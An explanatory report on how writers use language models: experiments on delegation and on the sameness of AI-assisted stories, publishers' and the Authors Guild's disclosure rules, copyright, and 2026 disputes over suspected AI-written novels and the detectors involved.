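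Copywriters can measure quality more practically, by counting clicks on their ads. Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, had experts and non-experts write ads and tested them this way on social media. Some participants used a model as a "ghostwriter" that produced most of the text, and others as a "sounding board" that commented on what they had written. The comments improved the non-experts' ads. Ghostwriting did not significantly improve the non-experts' ads and made the experts' ads worse, because the experts stayed too close to the model's first version.

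This result seems to conflict with Noy and Zhang's, in which people delegated whole drafts and got better grades. The results may differ because the tasks did. An advertisement has to make somebody stop scrolling, while a press release can be good even if it looks like other press releases.

Revising a generated draft improves it less reliably than one might expect, because people tend to leave fluent text alone. In an experiment on scientific abstracts, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors who did not know where the texts came from changed about 63 fewer characters on average in AI-generated abstracts than in human-written ones. Authors with doctorates, however, edited the AI-generated abstracts more heavily than the human-written ones. An experienced editor is therefore more likely to find the problems in a smooth draft, but editing it also takes up more of the time the draft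 was supposed to save.

None of these experiments found that delegation improved the work of people who already wrote well, although the strong writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment finished sooner.

### Better stories that resemble each other

A model can help individual writers while making writing as a whole less varied. If a hundred novelists each ask a model for a plot twist, every book may improve, but readers who buy several of the books will be disappointed if many of the twists are alike. Doshi and Hauser call this a social dilemma, because each writer has a reason to use the model even if writers as a group would be better off using it less.

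Researchers measure variety by using a program to turn each story into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then calculating how similar the lists are. Hosanagar and Ahn found an average similarity of 0.65 among stories that students wrote alone, 0.71 when students planned and ChatGPT drafted, 0.74 when students and ChatGPT shared every stage, and 0.78 when ChatGPT did everything. Stories that students planned and ChatGPT drafted kept some of the variety, but not all.

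Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested each role separately. Each very short story went through planning, drafting, and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo handling each of the six stages. Other people then rated the stories without knowing how they were produced.

Stories by all-AI chains got higher creativity ratings than those by all-human chains (5.10 versus 4.35 out of 7) but were much less varied (0.19 versus 0.53 on a scale where higher means more varied). Two AI chains that started from the same prompt each produced a story with a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

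Li and colleagues then gave people one role in an otherwise automated chain. The final stories scored 0.40 for variety when people did the revising, 0.36 when they planned, 0.28 when they wrote the draft and 0.21 when they only reviewed. (The paper attributes the 0.40 to reviewers, evidently by mistake.) Human revisers' changes survived because no model worked on the text after them, but their stories had the lowest average rating for creativity, 4.54, though the difference from the all-AI stories was not statistically significant. More survived of people's plans than of their drafts, because the models kept most of a plan's events while rewording everything. When a person wrote the draft, the models' revisions raised its ratings but removed much of what made it different.

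These results suggest that writers who want a distinctive story should do the planning or the final revision themselves, which partly supports those who keep control of structure. But the evidence is thin, because each role produced only about two dozen chains and the participants were online volunteers paid $3.25. Experienced writers might shape a draft more than they did.

Switching to another model is unlikely to solve the problem. Russell and colleagues compared five models, including some from rival companies, and found that their narrative choices were very similar.

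Writers can recover some variety by editing. In Jo and Raghavan's experiments, the models' first drafts were very similar, and many began with "I woke up". The finished stories by people using AI were about as varied in wording as those by people writing alone, but still more alike in style and narrative structure. People who copied little of the model's text wrote stories as varied as those by people writing alone, even though they had also asked the model for drafts.

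Jo and Raghavan also promised some people a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. In a second experiment, 400 people wrote a short pitch for a digital camera. AI users with the originality bonus copied less generated text and wrote more varied pitches, but with somewhat lower technical quality. The stories showed a similar tendency, but it was too weak to rule out chance.

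These experiments may overstate how similar professional novelists' books would become, because novelists have a stronger reason than a small bonus to sound different from their competitors. But participants with more experience of AI copied more of its text, so practice with the tools does not by itself make writers rely on them less.

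## What may writers delegate under publishers' rules, and what do they disclose?

Most rules let writers use a language model for research, ideas and corrections, but require them to disclose any of the model's wording that appears in the book. The rules differ on plots that a model invented but the author wrote up. In 2026 publishers and agents dropped several books over suspected AI use, mostly without publicly identifying the suspect passages.

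### Amazon and the Authors Guild

Anyone who self-publishes through Amazon's KDP must tell the company about AI-generated text, images and translations, even after editing them heavily. The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Authors* quotes this rule. Writers don't have to disclose using a model only to brainstorm or to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" their own text. Amazon was not making these disclosures public when the Guild described the rule.

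The Guild first issued its advice in February 2024 and revised it in May 2026. It calls the advice "guidelines, not rules", according to *Authors Guild Issues Updated AI Best Practices for Writers*. The earlier version told authors to rewrite any generated text in their own voice. It asked them to tell their publisher, and preferably their readers, if a work included "an appreciable amount" of AI-generated text, characters or plot. Authors did not have to disclose using AI for brainstorming or copy-editing.

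The Authors Guild emphasizes legal risk more in its announcement of the revision. An author who knowingly fails to disclose AI-generated content in a copyright application may be committing fraud on the US Copyright Office. The new version also sorts uses of AI into categories, because they do not all raise the same concerns, and covers background uses such as research and asking a model for feedback.

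Authors can also advertise that they wrote a book themselves. The Authors Guild launched its Human Authored mark early in 2025. According to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025), an author or publisher registers the book in a public database and uses the mark to show readers that a person wrote the text. The mark's accuracy therefore depends on the honesty of whoever registers the book.

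The Writers' Union of Canada opened the Human Authored mark to its almost 3,000 members in November 2026. *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that members who use the mark may use AI only for assistive purposes such as research and outlining. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has an interest in these disputes. Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure. A contract can at least record what an author used AI for, such as checking commas, rather than just classifying the book as AI-free or not.

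### What contracts say

A standard publishing contract restricts AI use even if it never mentions AI, because the author promises that the text is original to her. The Authors Guild says "original" here has the same meaning as in copyright law, which is that a human created the text. Its *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* warns that a publisher may be able to end the whole contract if a book contains more than a minimal amount of undisclosed AI-generated text.

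Newer clauses are more explicit. The Guild offers one that publishers are free to adopt, and Kill Zone Blog (2026) reproduces part of it. It requires the author to disclose any AI-generated text in the manuscript and limits that text to "a de minimis/5%" amount. The parties choose one of the two limits, and "de minimis" means too little to matter. In a 90,000-word novel, 5% is 4,500 words, nearly four times the length of the 1,200-word scene between Ruth and Daniel. The percentage doesn't settle how to count a paragraph that the author wrote, a model rewrote and the author then changed again.

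Tor, the science fiction and fantasy publisher owned by Macmillan, banned AI in its contracts with the novelist Ilona Andrews and her cover artist. In November 2026 it withdrew the cover of Andrews's *This Crown Will Not Rule Me* after confirming that somebody had used generative AI to make it. Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026) reports that two artists had warned about the cover in Instagram comments. The ban gave Tor grounds to withdraw the cover but did not stop it from reaching the public. Some Canadian publishers say they have to rely on trust because no technology can establish for certain who wrote a text, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How Canadian publishers are pushing back against AI* (2026).

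The Authors Guild also wants limits on publishers' use of AI. Its older advice accepted that publishers would use AI for proofreading, editing and marketing copy. In April 2026 it said they should not edit manuscripts with AI beyond basic spelling and grammar checks, and should get an author's written permission before uploading her work to any AI. The change protects authors from unknowingly breaking their promise of originality by accepting AI-generated paragraphs that an editor pasted in.

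Screenwriters have negotiated a different kind of protection. Book contracts mainly protect the publisher from what a writer might delegate, while the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the studios, which ran until 1 May 2026, mainly protected writers from what a studio might delegate. It contained four main terms:

- Text from a model did not count as a writer's work or as source material, so a studio could not use a generated script to reduce the credit of the writer it hired to rework it.
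- A studio had to tell a writer if it gave her AI-generated material.
- A studio could not require her to use AI.
- She could choose to use AI if the studio agreed and she followed its policies.

In 2025 the union's magazine, Written By, reported that the union had seen no evidence of studios generating scripts or assigning writers to work with generated material. The terms may have worked, or studios may have had little use for generated scripts yet.

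### Why a publisher needs to know

The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that copyright protects only human authorship, and that with current tools a prompt alone does not give a person enough control over the output to make her its author. A writer who uses AI still has copyright in the sentences she wrote, in sufficiently creative changes to a generated passage, and in the way she selected and arranged generated material. If she gives a model her own text to rewrite, she keeps the rights to whatever is still recognisably hers in the output.

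If the writer of Ruth and Daniel's novel generates chapter nine and publishes it almost unchanged, she has to disclose that the chapter is AI-generated and exclude it from her claim when she registers the book's copyright. Others would still need permission to reprint the novel, but in the United States they could probably copy much of chapter nine's wording, although her characters might still be protected.

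A publisher is unlikely to lose much money if one chapter of a book lacks copyright protection, since few pirates would bother with it. But if a whole novel is generated, the publisher is paying for exclusive rights that mostly don't exist. A publisher that doesn't know how much of a manuscript is generated can't tell how much of it copyright protects. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) argues that this commercial problem, more than literary ethics, explains why deals collapse over suspected AI use.

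### An outline written up by hand

The three main sets of rules differ on how to treat the same piece of work. The Guild's column combines its advice from before the May 2026 revision with its comments on *Shy Girl*.

| What the writer does | Amazon KDP | Authors Guild | US copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks an idea from a model's list | Nothing to report | Nothing to disclose | No effect |
| Has a model correct her grammar | Nothing to report | Nothing to disclose | No effect |
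| Writes every sentence herself from a model's detailed outline | Nothing to report | Tell the publisher and readers | Her text has protection |
| Has a model recast her paragraph | Unclear | Unclear | She keeps what is recognisably hers |
| Edits a passage that a model drafted | Report it | Tell the publisher; tell readers if the amount is more than minimal | Only her creative changes and arrangement have protection |

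Outlines are the most awkward case because the rules differ. Suppose a model plans every chapter of a novel, and the writer follows the plan but writes every word herself. Amazon doesn't require her to disclose this. The Copyright Office says that consulting a model's output without incorporating it does not affect the rights in a person's own work. But in older advice, the Guild says authors should tell readers if they used a detailed AI outline of plot, setting and characters. It also warns that an entirely generated plot may break the promise of originality in the writer's contract.

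The Guild accepts some outlining with AI. It listed outlining among the generally permissible uses in its comments on *Shy Girl*, and the Canadian version of the mark allows it. Presumably the Guild means to distinguish authors who get help with an outline from those who accept a model's outline whole, but many writers will fall somewhere between. Jennifer Lepp, for example, has used murders from ChatGPT in mysteries with regular characters of her own. A detector could not determine whether such plots are "entirely" generated.

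Rewriting is nearly as hard to classify. Lepp writes plain scenes and has Sudowrite expand them. Amazon would require her to disclose this if the program is creating new sentences of description, but not if it is improving her text, and she could describe it either way. A cautious author would disclose it, since Amazon does not make the declaration public.

### "Shy Girl" and the hired editor

In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* and stopped selling the British one, published the previous autumn. People online had already alleged that the book was AI-generated. According to the Authors Guild, a New York Times reporter then brought Hachette evidence, and the company announced the cancellation later that day. Hachette said the decision followed "a thorough and lengthy review of the text". The review may have begun before the reporter got in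 touch, but Hachette has not explained what it involved.

Ballard told the newspaper that she had not used AI to write the novel, but that someone she hired to edit it had. If that is true, she may not have been dishonest, but her explanation would still be a weak defence under a standard contract, because she promised that the text was original, and generated sentences break that promise no matter who added them. A writer who hires a freelance editor therefore needs to agree with them in advance which tools they may use.

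The Guild asked what evidence the newspaper had and whether Hachette gave Ballard a chance to respond. It also used the case to tell authors they must disclose "any AI-generated text, characters, or plot" to their publisher, which is stricter than the "appreciable amount" standard in its earlier guidance.

### Rowohlt and Thélyson Orélien

Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die") sold well in French and was in contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize. In October 2026 it fell out of contention over allegations of AI use and separate claims of plagiarism. Orélien then gave up compiling evidence that he had written it without AI, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026).

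Euronews' *Fall Thélyson Orélien* (2026) reports that Orélien's Canadian publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, announced on 21 October that he had used AI in writing the novel. The publisher also ended its relationship with him. He disputes the allegations, according to ntv's *Verlag trennt sich von Autor Thélyson Orélien* (2026).

Besides the style, Boréal had evidence from an outside analysis, which found AI-related markers in the metadata (hidden information stored with a document) of certain files, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026). But the publisher could not establish how he had used AI and said there might never be a definitive answer. Such markers can suggest that a file passed through an AI program, but they don't show whether the program wrote chapters or corrected accents.

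The German publisher Rowohlt had planned to publish a translation of Orélien's novel in spring 2027. It kept the book in its programme for some time before cancelling it on 13 November, according to *Rowohlt-Verlag zieht Konsequenzen* (Knipphals, 2026). *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that the publisher's stated reason was Orélien's failure to disclose his use of generative AI, which it said undermines authorship.

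A publisher can enforce a duty to disclose AI use much more easily than a limit on the amount of generated text. It would have to work out who wrote which sentences to show that an author exceeded 5%, but it can prove a breach of the duty by showing that he used AI for something he should have disclosed and didn't. Because a breach is so easy to show, the duty is also harsh if nobody told him which uses counted.

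### Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's eleven drafts

In November 2026, the agent Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates withdrew *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by her client Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, after it had sold in several countries. O'Keefe explained why in a letter to colleagues, which the newsletter writer Kathleen Schmidt has reposted in full.

A British publisher had contacted O'Keefe that morning after running the manuscript through Pangram Pro and getting a result "indicating AI generation in the text". She had earlier put portions of the novel through two other detectors, Grammarly's and Winston's, and both had classified them as human-written. Before writing the letter, she had told Mertens that she could no longer represent her. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that the deals O'Keefe is unwinding include one for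 two books with the German publisher Ullstein, and that Mertens is taking legal advice.

Mertens denies using a language model for her prose. She showed O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. She also cites her research in a public statement, which The Bookseller reported in *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. She admits using Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting.

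Neither side's evidence is conclusive. O'Keefe's letter omits how much of the text Pangram flagged and which passages, so nobody else can judge how serious the result was. Pangram rarely flags human writing, but it does make mistakes. Drafts are weaker evidence than they once were, because a dishonest author could also generate eleven drafts with a model. A word processor's record of edits over months would be more persuasive, though a patient person could fake it by retyping.

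The agency's own rule is also confusing. Its agreement forbids clients to use AI for anything "beyond background research", and O'Keefe wrote that she could not represent work that was "AI generated or enhanced". Taken literally, that would rule out the grammar correction Mertens admits to, which most other rules allow. O'Keefe evidently acted because of the Pangram result, but an author could not tell from the clause whether using a spelling checker breaks it.

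A deal for another first novel collapsed in July, and no detector played a public part. Minotaur, a Macmillan imprint, had won a fourteen-way auction for two books by Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Texas, with a reported bid of $2.4 million. His agency withdrew the manuscript. One of its agents, Marc Gerald, said they had asked Falade about AI during the submission and could no longer substantiate his answers. The agency indicated that parts of his account had changed. Falade says that the story, characters, structure and voice are his, and he offers time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. SmarterArticles stresses that nobody had said a machine wrote the book. An agency can reasonably drop a client whose account changes, but doing so doesn't establish who wrote the novel.

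In October, the Authors Guild gave publishers advice on detectors and undisclosed AI use. Its *AI Best Practices for Publishers* opens with authors' fear of false accusations from editors, readers and "imperfect AI detectors". Orna Ross, who directs the Alliance of Independent Authors, also calls for due process in *The detection wars* (Lynch, 2026). A fair procedure would at least show the author the flagged passages and give her time to explain them before anyone told her other publishers about the accusation.

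### Accusations in Amazon reviews

Readers accuse authors of using AI on less evidence than publishers do. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight mostly nonfiction categories. A model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and its scores closely matched a person's on a sample of 50 reviews.

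Thirty-eight of the reviews (4.4%) contained the accusation. The rate was highest for books about generative AI, at 35.1%, but all 13 of those accusations were about three titles. Gardening books had the next highest rate, 5.7%, partly because reviewers noticed generated pictures and authors who did not seem to exist.

Two of the 38 did not mention AI authorship. Of the other 36, eight relied mainly on the style of the prose, such as its em dashes, seven relied on shallow content, and seven gave no evidence. Only four pointed to visible traces of AI in the book, and three to a doubtful author. Two reviewers said AI had written books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Those accusations were certainly false, and others may have been, since the study could not check who wrote the newer books. Dibia concludes that some people now use "AI-generated" to mean formulaic.

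The 4.4% does not measure how many readers are suspicious, because the sample consists of prominent negative reviews, half of which gave one star. The accused books ranked about as high as the rest, but this does not show that accusations are harmless to authors. Every book in the study was already a bestseller, so any that accusations had ruined would be missing.

### Whom should a writer tell?

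The Authors Guild argues that readers have a right to know whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and that they feel cheated when they find out later. It suggests that authors mention substantial AI use in the acknowledgements, the introduction or the byline. A useful notice would name the task, because "made with AI" could mean that a model checked the timeline or that it drafted half the chapters.

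Authors have good reason not to disclose that they used AI. Dibia cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people trusted others less after learning they had used AI, even if they had already suspected it. An author who discloses therefore loses trust that she would otherwise lose only if someone found out. Coral Hart advises authors not to disclose, according to Entangled Text, but they can't follow that advice on Amazon's KDP form, which requires the declaration. Most authors in BookBub's survey who used AI did not tell readers.

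Some of those authors compare a model to an uncredited ghostwriter or editor. The comparison gives some support for not telling readers, who have long bought celebrity memoirs without asking who wrote them, but it doesn't justify not telling the publisher. A ghostwriter owns what she writes until she signs over the rights, so the publisher gets the rights to the whole book, but a model's wording has no American copyright to sign over.

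A novelist and her publisher could attach to the contract a list of subtasks she may delegate to a model, like the checklist in the ghostwriting guidelines, which Mediabistro recommends for opening contract talks. She would then know whether she could use a model's outline, and if the list allowed it, her editor would have no reason to investigate after learning that she had.
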